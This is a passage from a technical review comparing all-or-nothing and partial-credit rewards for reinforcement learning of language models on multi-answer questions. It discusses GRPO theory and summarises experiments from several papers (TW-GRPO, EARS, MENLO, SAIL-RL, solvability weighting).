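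GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the second stage. In a group that contains only {B} and {B, D}, rewards of 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Once the policy has settled on {B}, switching to all-or-nothing therefore doesn't help it reach {B, D} any faster. The two rules differ in groups that also contain other answers. For the policy in the table, 85% of groups of eight contain no {B, D}, so all-or-nothing gives them no signal. Partial credit was supposed to help in these groups, and half credit does give a signal in most of them, but that signal always favours {B}.

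### The experiment with writing constraints

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. For each pair of writing constraints they tested, they added both constraints to 4,000 ordinary prompts. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Another required exactly 13 numbers and each word on a new line. They trained the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 responses per prompt, and compared a reward of 0.5 for each constraint met with a reward of 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

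When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could teach it only that constraint, while full credit could teach it both. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

In the main experiment, full credit taught the model both constraints in only about half of the runs. In the rest, the model learned neither, which is worse than learning just the easier one. The result depended on whether the model produced enough fully correct responses early on. If 1% of responses were fully correct, 62% of groups of 96 would contain at least one, so the starting rate was probably lower. Full credit would probably fail more often with the groups of 8 or 16 that many projects use.

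Other pairs of constraints behaved differently. The model learned to use every standard punctuation mark and to mention at least seven names from a list under either reward, although one of these was much easier for it at the start. Another pair required starting with a verb and counting from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. On that pair, partial credit succeeded and full credit failed. So a large difference in starting probabilities doesn't by itself predict that partial credit will stall. Shang and colleagues chose the reported pairs to illustrate typical behaviour, so the results don't show how common each outcome is.

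### How far the theorem applies

The theorem's exact conditions are extreme. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, {B} must start with a probability of about 95% or more and {B, D} with less than about 0.001%. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand groups of 96 answers would contain {B, D}, so all-or-nothing rewards would almost never produce a signal in practice. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that training uses the exact effect of every possible answer, including those it would almost never sample.

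In simulations by Shang and colleagues, training stalled under milder conditions, when the best answer started with a probability of 5% to 15% and the mediocre one with 50%. It also stalled when they used sampled answers. But the mediocre answer earned 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and half credit attracts the policy less strongly than that.

A more basic limit is the assumption that the answers have nothing in common. In a language model, training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each answer a list of features, a vector. The score of {B, D} then changes for two reasons:

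rate of change of {B, D}'s score = its own probability × its own advantage × the squared length of its vector + {B}'s probability × {B}'s advantage × the similarity between the two vectors

Here similarity is the vectors' inner product, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. If it is negative, rewarding {B} pushes {B, D} down and makes the stall worse, and in some cases the policy never reaches the best answer. If it is positive, rewarding {B} also lifts {B, D}. Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit no longer causes the long stall when the answers are similar enough.

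Answering {B} and answering {B, D} plausibly take similar reasoning. Both require the policy to recognise that 23 is prime, and a response that ends in {B} may already contain most of the divisions needed to reach {B, D}. The writing constraints had less in common, since starting with a verb does little to help keep every later word in alphabetical order. Partial credit may therefore be safer on multi-answer questions than in the constraint experiment. But if the policy answers {B} because it stops at the first correct option, it has skipped the work needed for D, and rewarding that answer could make the policy less likely to check the remaining options.

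Shang and colleagues also prove that refusing credit to a very similar half-right answer can prevent the policy from ever settling on the best one. Their result requires the downward push on {B} to be stronger than the upward push on {B, D}, where the push on an answer is its probability times the size of its advantage. Ordinary all-or-nothing scoring never meets this condition. If {B, D} earns 1, every wrong answer earns 0, and {B, D} has probability q, then the average reward is q. The push on {B} is therefore π({B}) × q, and the push on {B, D} is q × (1 − q). Because π({B}) is at most 1 − q, the push on {B} can't exceed the push on {B, D}. The failure requires a rule that scores {B} below other wrong answers.

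### What the spread of rewards shows

Dang and colleagues prefer partial credit for a different reason. They found that rewards within a group varied more on multi-answer questions with all-or-nothing scoring than on single-answer questions, and they argue that this larger spread makes it harder for training to converge. Their method, TW-GRPO, combines subset credit with extra weight on the more informative words in a response. The spread of rewards fell faster with this method, which they took as a sign of stable and efficient learning.

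In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that policy gradient is slow when the reward's variance is low at the start. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum.

They also compared six reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences, after putting their rewards on a common scale. The policy was a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. After one pass through the training data, the correlation between the initial variance of a model's rewards and the policy's improvement on the true reward was 0.83. One reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar rewards. The policy improved more slowly with it than with less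 accurate models that separated the responses more clearly.

Part of the disagreement arises because "variance" can mean either the spread of rewards across responses or the noise in the estimated direction of each training step. Razin and colleagues measure the first and distinguish it from the second. Dang and colleagues worry about unstable training, which is closer to the second, but their evidence is the spread of rewards. GRPO complicates the comparison further because it divides by that spread, which cancels any difference in scale.

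The spread can also shrink for good or bad reasons, as the next table shows.

| Policy | Reward variance with half credit for {B} | Reward variance with all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% {B}, 2% {B, D}, 18% earning 0 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| 99% {B}, 1% {B, D} | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 50% {B}, 50% {B, D} | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| 100% {B, D} | 0 | 0 |

High initial variance doesn't guarantee that the policy is learning the right answer. Half credit starts with more than twice the variance of all-or-nothing, but it moves the first policy away from {B, D}. Shang and colleagues likewise observe that, in their theorem, partial credit has the higher variance at the start and the stall comes later, when the variance collapses.

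A falling spread under partial credit is equally ambiguous, because the policy could be approaching {B, D} or settling on {B}. Dang and colleagues' curve cannot distinguish the two on its own. Plotting exact-match accuracy alongside it would, since accuracy rises if the policy approaches {B, D} and stays near zero if it settles on {B}.

### When each reward should learn faster

The policy should learn faster with all-or-nothing rewards than with partial credit when most groups contain at least one exact answer and half-right answers are even more common. For a 95% chance of an exact answer in the group, the policy needs a success rate of about 31% with eight responses per group, 17% with 16, or 3% with 96. The same question can therefore suit all-or-nothing rewards in a project that samples large groups and partial credit in one that samples small groups. The case for all-or-nothing is stronger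 if the policy gets half-right answers through a habit that leads away from the full set, such as stopping at the first correct option.

The policy should learn faster with partial credit when exact answers almost never appear and half-right answers come from reasoning that it can extend. A credit of 0.2 is safer than 0.5 in groups that contain an exact answer, but GRPO removes the difference in groups without one. If the policy finds all the correct options about equally easy, the choice of reward should matter less, as it did with Shang and colleagues' evenly matched constraints.

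A designer can check these conditions before training by sampling a few dozen responses to each question and counting how many are exact and how many are half-right. These counts will change as the policy improves. Sun and colleagues' results support starting with partial credit when exact answers are missing, and the theorem supports dropping it before half-right answers crowd out the rest. For multi-answer questions, it is sensible to switch to all-or-nothing rewards when exact sets begin to appear in most groups. Shang and colleagues suggest studying rewards that vary between questions as well as over time. A ten-option question could then keep partial credit after a four-option one had switched to all-or-nothing.

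## Training runs that compare all-or-nothing and partial credit

Only one published experiment seems to have trained the same model on the same multi-answer questions with both all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that takes video as input, for 500 steps on 1,000 questions from CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated videos in which simple objects move and collide. All were counterfactual questions about what would have happened if, for example, one of the objects had been missing. Some have one correct option and some have several.

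### All-or-nothing against subset credit on video questions

Dang and colleagues tested each reward with plain GRPO and with TW-GRPO, their token-weighted variant. Their partial-credit runs used proportional subset credit. The table gives exact-match accuracy on CLEVRER.

| Training method | Reward | Multi-answer questions | Single-answer questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | All-or-nothing | 32.3% | 50.4% | 41.1% |
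| GRPO | Subset credit | 28.1% | 58.3% | 41.2% |
| TW-GRPO | All-or-nothing | 26.0% | 64.9% | 42.6% |
| TW-GRPO | Subset credit | 42.5% | 60.9% | 50.4% |

With plain GRPO, subset credit made the model 4.2 points worse on multi-answer questions and hardly changed its overall score. With TW-GRPO, it made the model 16.5 points better on multi-answer questions and 7.8 points better overall. Dang and colleagues write that soft rewards, their name for subset credit, "consistently outperform fixed rewards across settings", but for exact-match accuracy this holds only with TW-GRPO. In their abstract, they present the 50.4% as an 18.8-point improvement over Video-R1, an earlier model with different training data. Plain GRPO with all-or-nothing rewards had already reached 41.1% on the same 1,000 questions.

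On questions with one correct option, subset credit and the all-or-nothing rule give the same rewards, 1 for choosing only that option and 0 for anything else. Yet with plain GRPO, subset credit raised accuracy on these questions by 7.9 points. This is probably because subset credit encourages the policy to choose fewer options, which tends to help when only one is correct and hurt when several are.

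Another set of scores fits this explanation. Dang and colleagues also marked the multi-answer questions with subset credit. With plain GRPO, incomplete answers contributed 23.1 points to the average mark after all-or-nothing training and 29.5 points after training with subset credit. With TW-GRPO, they contributed 28.2 points after all-or-nothing training and 21.9 after training with subset credit, so the policy trained with subset credit was less cautious. It is not clear why the effect reverses.

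### What else TW-GRPO changes

Besides weighting tokens, TW-GRPO drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It also averages over all the tokens in a group, so long responses count for more than they do in GRPO. In one further run, Dang and colleagues used TW-GRPO and subset credit but switched off the token weights. This model scored 36.6% on multi-answer questions and 48.6% overall. Under subset credit, then, the token weights account for only 5.9 of the 14.4 points that separate TW-GRPO from plain GRPO on multi-answer questions. (Taken literally, the published formula would still weight tokens unevenly at this setting, but the paper describes the run as having no weights.)

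In these runs, subset credit helped only when combined with at least one of TW-GRPO's other changes. The results don't show which ones it depends on, because there is no matching all-or-nothing run without token weights.

The benefit of the token weights is also hard to interpret. When Dang and colleagues applied them only to actual text, the overall score was 46.0%, lower than the 48.6% without any weights. The score reached 50.4% only when they also weighted the padding, the filler added to make short responses as long as the others. At least on CLEVRER, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the method works by concentrating on informative words.

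The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for any of these figures, and the method is sensitive to other settings. With TW-GRPO and subset credit, multi-answer accuracy was 26.0% with four responses per group, 42.5% with eight and 37.2% with twelve. Reducing the group size from eight to four therefore lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, the same drop as switching to all-or-nothing rewards. Reducing the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, which makes responses less random, lowered accuracy by 9 points. Some of these differences may be real, since a small group gives a weaker signal, but the 4.2-point advantage of all-or-nothing rewards under plain GRPO could easily be chance.

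One of the four main results also has a small inconsistency. The other CLEVRER results imply that about 43% of the test questions have a single correct option. With that share, the two accuracies for plain GRPO and all-or-nothing rewards would average 40.1%, but the paper gives 41.1%.

### Single-answer and multi-answer training data

Dang and colleagues also tested whether a model needs multi-answer questions in training. They trained models with plain GRPO on questions from CLEVRER and two other video collections, NExT-GQA and STAR. They made the multi-answer questions for NExT-GQA and STAR by inverting single-answer ones. The table shows exact-match accuracy on multi-answer questions.

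| Source of training questions | Trained on single-answer questions | Trained on multi-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 18.2% | 32.3% |
| NExT-GQA | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| STAR | 2.6% | 1.5% |

On CLEVRER, multi-answer training gained 14.1 points and lost only 1.1 points on single-answer questions. Multi-answer accuracy also rose under TW-GRPO, from 22.8% to 42.5%. These differences are larger than most of those between rewards and appeared under both training methods, so the benefit of training on genuine multi-answer questions is the paper's best-supported finding.

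Inverted questions did not have this benefit. The two STAR models almost never selected the exact set of correct options, but they earned about 41% of the marks under subset credit. Nearly all of that credit must have come from incomplete answers, which suggests that the models usually chose too few options. All-or-nothing rewards evidently did not correct this when the multi-answer questions were made by inversion.

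Multi-answer training also led to higher scores than single-answer training on MMVU, a test of expert knowledge applied to videos. The gain was 2.4 points with CLEVRER questions, 0.3 with NExT-GQA and 1.4 with STAR. However, the model scored 65.1% after multi-answer training on CLEVRER, while the untrained model scored 65.4% when it answered directly and 63.0% when it reasoned first. The gain over single-answer training is therefore weak evidence of any new ability.

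### Text questions with a penalised reward

Li and colleagues trained on text questions with their penalised rule. They kept this rule fixed because they were studying how to spread the learning signal across responses.

The training runs used two datasets of four-option questions. MCTACO tests common sense about time. In one example, a boy jumps into a pond and swims towards some ducks, and the model must choose everything that could plausibly have happened after he left the pond. "He dried off", "he went home" and "his mother gave him a bath" are all correct. MCTACO supplied 2,000 questions for training and 455 for testing. MMLU-Multi, which draws on a broad test of academic knowledge, supplied 2,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, generated the answers in MMLU-Multi, so some of its answer keys may be wrong.

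Their method, EARS, makes two changes to GRPO:

- **Entropy weighting.** The training code ranks the eight responses in a group by how uncertain the model was while writing them. The more uncertain responses then count for more in the group's average and standard deviation. This extra weight fades during training.
- **A reasoning reward.** A separate model scores how closely the reasoning resembles that of four stronger models. The policy earns this reward only if its answer is correct.

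The table gives exact-match accuracy.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MCTACO | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B, MCTACO | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 48.2% | 18.9% | 40.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.4% | 58.4% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| GRPO | 82.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 49.2% |
| GRPO with reasoning reward | 82.9% | 58.7% | 65.1% | 49.9% |
| GRPO with entropy weighting | 87.5% | 60.5% | 78.9% | 52.4% |
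| EARS (both) | 89.2% | 62.9% | 79.6% | 54.5% |

In all four columns, plain GRPO with the penalised rule did better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct answers, and EARS did better than GRPO. Most of EARS's gain came from entropy weighting. For Qwen on MCTACO, the 7-point gain is about 32 more questions out of 455. The paper gives one figure per setting and no error bars. Making the entropy weighting fade faster changed the score from 86.2% to 84.8% and then to 89.2%, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

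The entropy weights change only the average and spread against which GRPO compares every reward, so uncertain responses get no bonus. During the first 200 steps, the most uncertain fifth of responses were exact 29% of the time, incomplete 51% and wrong 20%. The least uncertain fifth were exact 22% of the time, incomplete 14% and wrong 64%. If the same pattern holds within groups, giving uncertain responses more weight raises the average correctness reward from about −0.28 to −0.19, which puts an incomplete answer, at −0.5, further below average. Part of EARS's success may therefore come from discouraging incomplete answers more strongly, although Li and colleagues attribute it to better exploration.

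Training Qwen on MMLU-Multi helped it on MCTACO much more than the reverse. After training on MMLU-Multi, Qwen scored 63.5% on MCTACO with GRPO and 78.5% with EARS, up from 18.7% without training. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the required form and to choose more than one option. After training on MCTACO, Qwen scored 48.0% on MMLU-Multi with GRPO and 51.3% with EARS, compared with 48.2% without training. EARS also beat GRPO in both directions for Llama (41.3% against 33.0% on MCTACO, and 50.7% against 44.5% on MMLU-Multi).

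Every reinforcement learning run, including the GRPO baseline, used the penalised rule, and no ablation replaces it, so these results don't show that it is better than another reward. All-or-nothing rewards would have been practical to test, because about 28% of responses were exact in those first 200 steps. If every question had that success rate, 92% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one exact answer.

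The closest thing to a test of the reward is a comparison of reasoning bonuses. When Li and colleagues gave the bonus even for wrong answers, exact-match accuracy on MCTACO fell from 89.2% to 84.6%, while average F1 barely changed (0.959 and 0.958). Doubling the bonus, while still requiring a correct answer, reduced accuracy to 82.2%. An extra reward can evidently reduce the number of exactly correct sets with little effect on overlap, so F1 alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

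### Sets of labels on videos

No equivalent comparison on text questions seems to exist, so the remaining evidence is indirect. The nearest task is in *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026), in which a model has to attach every applicable safety label to a video. The model first learns from the correct label sets by supervised fine-tuning and then trains with GRPO. The paper compares an exact-match reward with Jaccard and with the Tversky index, which gives separate weights, here a and b, to the two kinds of error:

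Tversky = correct labels chosen / (correct labels chosen + a × wrong labels chosen + b × correct labels missed)

With a = b = 1, this is the same as Jaccard. The paper reports that the exact-match reward led to suboptimal learning and recommends rewards based on overlap. Supervised fine-tuning before GRPO should have made exact matches more common, so the result is stronger evidence against all-or-nothing scoring. But a labelling model chooses from the same list for every video, while each multi-answer question has new options, so getting a label right on one video is more likely to help with the next.

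### Word overlap in short answers

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, ran the most careful comparison on any related task. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several linked facts. They tried three rewards, with three runs of each:

- exact match, which pays 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word
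- F1 between the words of the answer and those of the reference
- F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format

The table shows average exact-match accuracy over seven test sets for the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps of each run. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
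| F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| F1 with floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The exact-match reward came last in all three sets of runs, even though the models were tested on exact match. If the rewards made no difference, the exact-match reward would come last all three times with probability 1/27 (about 4%), and the probability that some reward would do so is 1/9. The gap could also shrink with longer training. When the third set of runs continued to around step 310, the exact-match reward reached 31.8%, slightly above F1 with the floor at 30.9% but below plain F1 at 35.2%.

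Jayadas and colleagues suggest that groups in which every response earned 0 hurt training with exact match. Early in training, fewer than 5% of responses were exact and each group had five responses, so about 79% of groups would contain no exact answer if all questions were equally hard. They did not record the actual share, and they point out that larger groups might solve the problem without partial credit.

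Their results also differ from the multi-answer case in two ways. First, some of the benefit of F1 may come from giving credit to correct answers that are worded differently, which isn't an issue with option letters. If the reference answer is "Marie Curie", a model that writes "Curie" gets 0 for exact match and 0.67 for F1. Second, on questions that needed several searches, the models trained on exact match left 22.8% of their attempts unfinished, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match models were the most accurate. A model that only has to read a question and list letters is less likely to run out of space.

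Results with larger models are mixed. Jayadas and colleagues cite one experiment in which an F1 reward also beat an exact-match reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. In another they cite, with models of 3 billion parameters and above, the F1 reward did worse because the policy stopped giving final answers.

### Near misses when grading

In the experiments of Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, the model's task was to grade other models' writing. It read two responses to the same prompt, in one of 47 varieties of language, and gave each a grade from 1 to 5. The basic reward was 1 for each grade that matched the human one. "Smoothing" added 0.5 for a grade that was off by one, and a separate bonus paid 1 if the model put the two responses in the right order. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

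| Reward | Grading accuracy (macro-F1) | Correct preference between responses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grade only | 37.1 | 58.3% |
| With smoothing | 37.3 | 51.5% |
| With ordering bonus | 37.1 | 60.5% |
| With both | 39.4 | 60.0% |

On its own, partial credit for near misses hardly changed the grades' F1 but made the preferences much worse. This may be because partial credit rewards safe grades. Suppose the model gives a response a 40% chance of deserving 3, a 20% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 5. Under the exact rule, its best choices are 3 and 5, each worth 0.4 on average. With partial credit, a grade of 4 earns 0.6 on average and the others earn 0.5. If a model gives many responses a middling grade, its grades will often fail to show which of two responses is better.

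The ordering bonus would counteract this habit, which may be why smoothing helped only when the bonus was also used. Subset credit also encourages safe answers, but the size of the effect may differ because the options in a multi-answer question, unlike grades, usually don't lie on a scale.

### Rewards from another model's judgement

In *SAIL-RL*, Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. A language model judged its reasoning for logic, factual support and consistency with the answer. When the judge gave each of the three a score of 0 or 1, the trained model scored 49.6% on MathVision, 63.8% on LogicVista and 66.1% on MMMU. When the judge could give any score between 0 and 1, the results were 47.5%, 59.4% and 62.8%.

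The 0-or-1 scores still allowed partial credit, because the reward was the average over the three points, and reasoning that passed two of them earned 2/3. This makes the result weaker evidence for all-or-nothing rewards than it looks. Shu and colleagues also attribute part of the difference to noise, since a language model cannot reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8. That noise does not arise when a program compares sets of letters, because the program gives the same answer the same score every time, whichever rule it uses.

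Another of their more relevant experiments compared multiplying and averaging the three scores that make up the full reward. These are for the reasoning, the answer, and deciding correctly whether the question needed reasoning. Multiplying gives 0 if any score is 0, while averaging gives credit for each part separately. A wrong answer with perfect scores on the other two parts would earn 0 from multiplication and 0.67 from averaging. Multiplication did better on all three tests (49.4% against 46.1%, 63.8% against 60.7%, and 66.1% against 63.8%). This supports requiring different kinds of success together, but it is weaker evidence for requiring every correct option in a multi-answer question, where getting one right may be a step towards getting the others.

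*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of partial credit on open-ended questions, most of them medical. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with each, and a larger model checked every response against up to 12 criteria. One rule gave 1 for each satisfied criterion and 0 otherwise. The other gave 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. Both rules averaged these scores over the criteria. The penalty for wrong content raised the score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, from 32.7 to 36.4, and the average over six medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5. The average over three general tests fell from 64.7 to 63.0. Each rule had only one training run.

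Zhu and colleagues suspect that, without the penalty, a model can earn more by writing longer answers that touch on more criteria, even if some of the added content is false. Similarly, if a multi-answer question rewarded every correct option chosen and deducted nothing for wrong ones, a model could always earn full marks by choosing every option. The experiment supports deducting something for wrong options, as subset credit and the penalised rule already do, but it doesn't test whether an incomplete answer should earn anything.

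A related method, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), bases the reward on the share of checklist items that a response satisfies. Its developers identify two drawbacks: the model that checks each item can make mistakes, and incomplete responses can earn rewards. Only the second applies when a program checks option letters.

### The comparisons side by side

Shang and colleagues also provide indirect evidence from an experiment with pairs of writing constraints, in which either reward could perform better. The table covers the training runs above.

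| Task | Model | Rules compared | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-answer video questions, plain GRPO (Dang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All-or-nothing and subset credit | All-or-nothing better on multi-answer questions, 32.3% to 28.1%; overall scores equal | No reported repeats |
| The same questions, TW-GRPO (Dang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All-or-nothing and subset credit | Subset credit better on multi-answer questions, 42.5% to 26.0% | No reported repeats; several changes to GRPO at once |
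| Multi-answer text questions (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | None; penalised rule throughout | EARS better than GRPO, 89.2% to 82.2% for Qwen on MCTACO | No test of the reward rule |
| Safety labels on videos (*Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization*) | Vision-language model | Exact match, Jaccard and Tversky | Overlap rewards better | Same labels for every video |
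| Short answers found by searching (Jayadas and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Exact match and two forms of word F1 | F1 better, about 30.6% to 27.1% | F1 also credits correct answers in different words |
| Grading pairs of responses (Whitehouse and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Exact grade, with and without credit for near misses | Little change in F1; preferences worse, 51.5% to 58.3% | Grades lie on a scale |
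| Image questions, scores for reasoning (Shu and colleagues) | SAIL-VL2-8B | 0-or-1 and continuous scores | 0-or-1 better by 2.1 to 4.4 points | Noisy judge; both allow partial credit |
| Image questions, combined reward (Shu and colleagues) | SAIL-VL2-8B | Multiplying and averaging the parts | Multiplying better by 2.3 to 3.3 points | Parts measure different skills |
| Open-ended medical questions (Zhu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Partial credit with and without a penalty for wrong content | Penalty better on medical tests, 51.5 to 49.3 | One training run each; no all-or-nothing rule |

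## Effects on reasoning as distinct from answers

The training runs described so far mostly measured whether models gave the right answers. A reward that is hard to earn by guessing might also improve reasoning, because training would reinforce lucky guesses and careless elimination less often. No comparison of all-or-nothing and partial credit on multi-answer questions seems to have measured this effect. The available evidence comes from single-answer questions, mathematics problems and artificial logic puzzles.

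### What accuracy leaves out

Two models can have the same accuracy but reason very differently. Suppose one model solves 60% of a set of questions by sound reasoning and gets the rest wrong. Another solves 40% by sound reasoning and guesses a third of the rest correctly. Both score 60%, so a change in the reward that turned the first model into the second would leave accuracy unchanged.

Process accuracy is the share of responses in which both the reasoning steps and the final answer are correct. Schumann and Riezler calculate it only for responses with correct final answers, and get 100% for the first model and 67% for the second.

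Comparing process accuracy across different kinds of question can mislead. Blind guesses succeed less often on multi-answer questions, so a larger share of right answers comes from sound reasoning even if the policy reasons no better. To find out whether a reward improved reasoning, an experimenter has to test the trained models on the same questions with the same definition of a right answer.

### How to judge reasoning

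Schumann and Riezler gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the question, the correct answer and the reasoning, and had it judge whether the reasoning was fully correct.

Schumann and Riezler checked the judge, GPT-4.1, in two ways. On 200 solutions to school mathematics problems that people had already assessed, it agreed with the human verdict 97% of the time. It rejected all 91 solutions that people had rejected, along with six of the 109 they had accepted. For the second check, Schumann and Riezler took 200 worked solutions from AQuA and replaced one number in each with a random one. The judge accepted 159 of the originals and caught the error in the altered versions of 154 of those. It rejected the other 41 originals, and Schumann and Riezler found a mistake in every one.

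These checks cover only arithmetic and algebra. The judge may be less reliable in subjects such as medicine, where the steps are harder to verify.

Reasoning is harder to judge on multi-answer questions because it has to justify a decision about every option. In the prime-number question, a response might test four of the numbers properly, reject 33 because its digits repeat, and choose {B, D}. A judge who requires fully correct reasoning would reject this response, while one who scores each option separately would give it four out of five. Judging the reasoning therefore involves the same choice between all-or-nothing and partial credit as judging the answer.

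### Questions the model cannot solve

Right answers with wrong reasoning are most common on questions that the model cannot solve. Schumann and Riezler call a question solvable if the model's true success rate is higher than the 1/n expected from guessing among n options. They estimate the probability of this by sampling G responses and counting the number of right answers, s. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution:

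success rate ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + G − s)

solvability = probability that the success rate is above 1/n

For a five-option question and 32 responses, the formula gives:

| Right answers out of 32 | Solvability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 95% |

Blind guessing would produce about six right answers. On AQuA, this estimate closely followed the share of questions where at least one of the 32 responses had fully correct reasoning.

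Schumann and Riezler also tested whether right answers to nearly unsolvable questions make poor training examples. They grouped questions by how many of 32 responses were right, took 2,000 questions from each group, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one right response to each. Accuracy improved less with examples from the hardest questions than from somewhat easier ones, but the benefit declined again as the questions became easier still. They repeated each experiment five times, and the pattern held for algebra, medical and social questions.

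GRPO and DrGRPO give the largest advantage to a response that is the only correct one in its group. To correct this, Schumann and Riezler multiply each DrGRPO advantage by the question's solvability. On a five-option question, this reduces the advantage of a single correct response among 32 from 0.97 to 0.006. If ten of the 32 are correct, the advantage of each falls only from 0.69 to 0.65.

They trained Llama 3 1B on AQuA with and without this adjustment, three times each, and tested it on multiple-choice versions of three mathematics datasets.

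| Test | Measure | Untrained | DrGRPO | DrGRPO with solvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Process accuracy | 47.0% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| AQuA | Answer accuracy | 41.9% | 58.9% | 59.5% |
| MATH | Process accuracy | 45.7% | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| MATH | Answer accuracy | 45.1% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| GSM8K | Process accuracy | 66.0% | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| GSM8K | Answer accuracy | 55.6% | 77.4% | 78.2% |

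The MATH results show how much answer accuracy can hide. Ordinary DrGRPO raised it by 17.4 points but raised process accuracy by only 0.6. Multiplying the two measures suggests that soundly reasoned right answers rose from about 21% to 29% of all responses, while right answers with faulty reasoning rose from about 24% to 34%. (These shares are rough, because Schumann and Riezler measured process accuracy on 200 questions and answer accuracy on 2,000.)

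The solvability adjustment raised process accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points and answer accuracy by less than a point. Both gains were statistically significant across the three datasets. However, the adjusted model's answers varied less, so it was less likely to find at least one right answer in four attempts.

Schumann and Riezler repeated the comparison with Aya 8B, a model that takes images as input, on the task of working out where or when a photograph was taken. When the training and test tasks matched, the adjustment raised process accuracy by about 5 points and answer accuracy by about half a point. Reasoning sometimes improved even when answers did not. Ordinary DrGRPO training on dates raised the model's process accuracy on locations from 47.0% to 57.7%, while its answer accuracy fell from 46.4% to 46.0%.

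These experiments support the idea that reinforcing lucky answers less can improve reasoning, even when the reward depends only on the final answer. All-or-nothing scoring of multi-answer questions also reinforces lucky answers less, but it does so by making them rarer, so the benefit may differ.

The solvability formula could overestimate solvability on multi-answer questions if its threshold is the success rate of blind guessing. For a five-option question, that rate is 1 in 31, so a single success in 32 attempts gives a solvability of 71%. But a policy that can correctly judge two options and guesses the other three would succeed 1 time in 8 without being able to solve the question. A safer threshold would be the success rate of a model with similar partial knowledge, if the designer can estimate it.

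### Training on a model's own majority answer

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of reinforcement learning that needs no answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the training code treats the most common answer as correct. Responses that match it receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. On medical multiple-choice questions, this training made the model's answers more uniform but did not improve its majority-vote accuracy.

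To find out whether the subject or the format was responsible, Fan and colleagues trained the same model on the same American Mathematics Competitions problems with the same procedure, once with free-form answers and once with four options. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

Their explanation is that wrong answers are more likely to match when there are fewer possible answers. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight free-form responses give 7, 7, 5, 9, 15, 18, 20 and 24. The training code wrongly treats 7, the most common answer, as correct and rewards two responses, but it correctly gives the other six nothing. On a question with four options, eight wrong responses can only be divided among three options. If five choose B, two choose C and one chooses D, five wrong responses earn the reward and training pushes the policy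 towards B.

Fan and colleagues defined a "protection gap" as the share of rewards that agree with the true answer key minus the share of questions on which the majority answer is right. The gap was 0.246 for free-form answers and 0.001 for four-option multiple-choice questions, so multiple choice offered almost no protection from a wrong majority.

This supports using a larger answer space, because flawed reasoning then converges less often on the same answer. A multi-answer question with four options has 15 possible answers instead of four, so it might offer more protection than a single-answer question. But this depends on errors varying. If most responses to the prime-number question stop at the first correct option, those responses will all answer {B}.

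The experiment does not test all-or-nothing scoring, because both versions used 0-or-1 rewards and neither included multi-answer questions. The free-form version also removed the options, which changes the task as well as the number of possible answers. More importantly, RLVR has a true answer key, so {B} would receive no reward under all-or-nothing scoring no matter how many responses agreed on it. The danger in RLVR is that flawed reasoning can reach the right answer and be rewarded, and Fan and colleagues measured accuracy, not the soundness of the reasoning.

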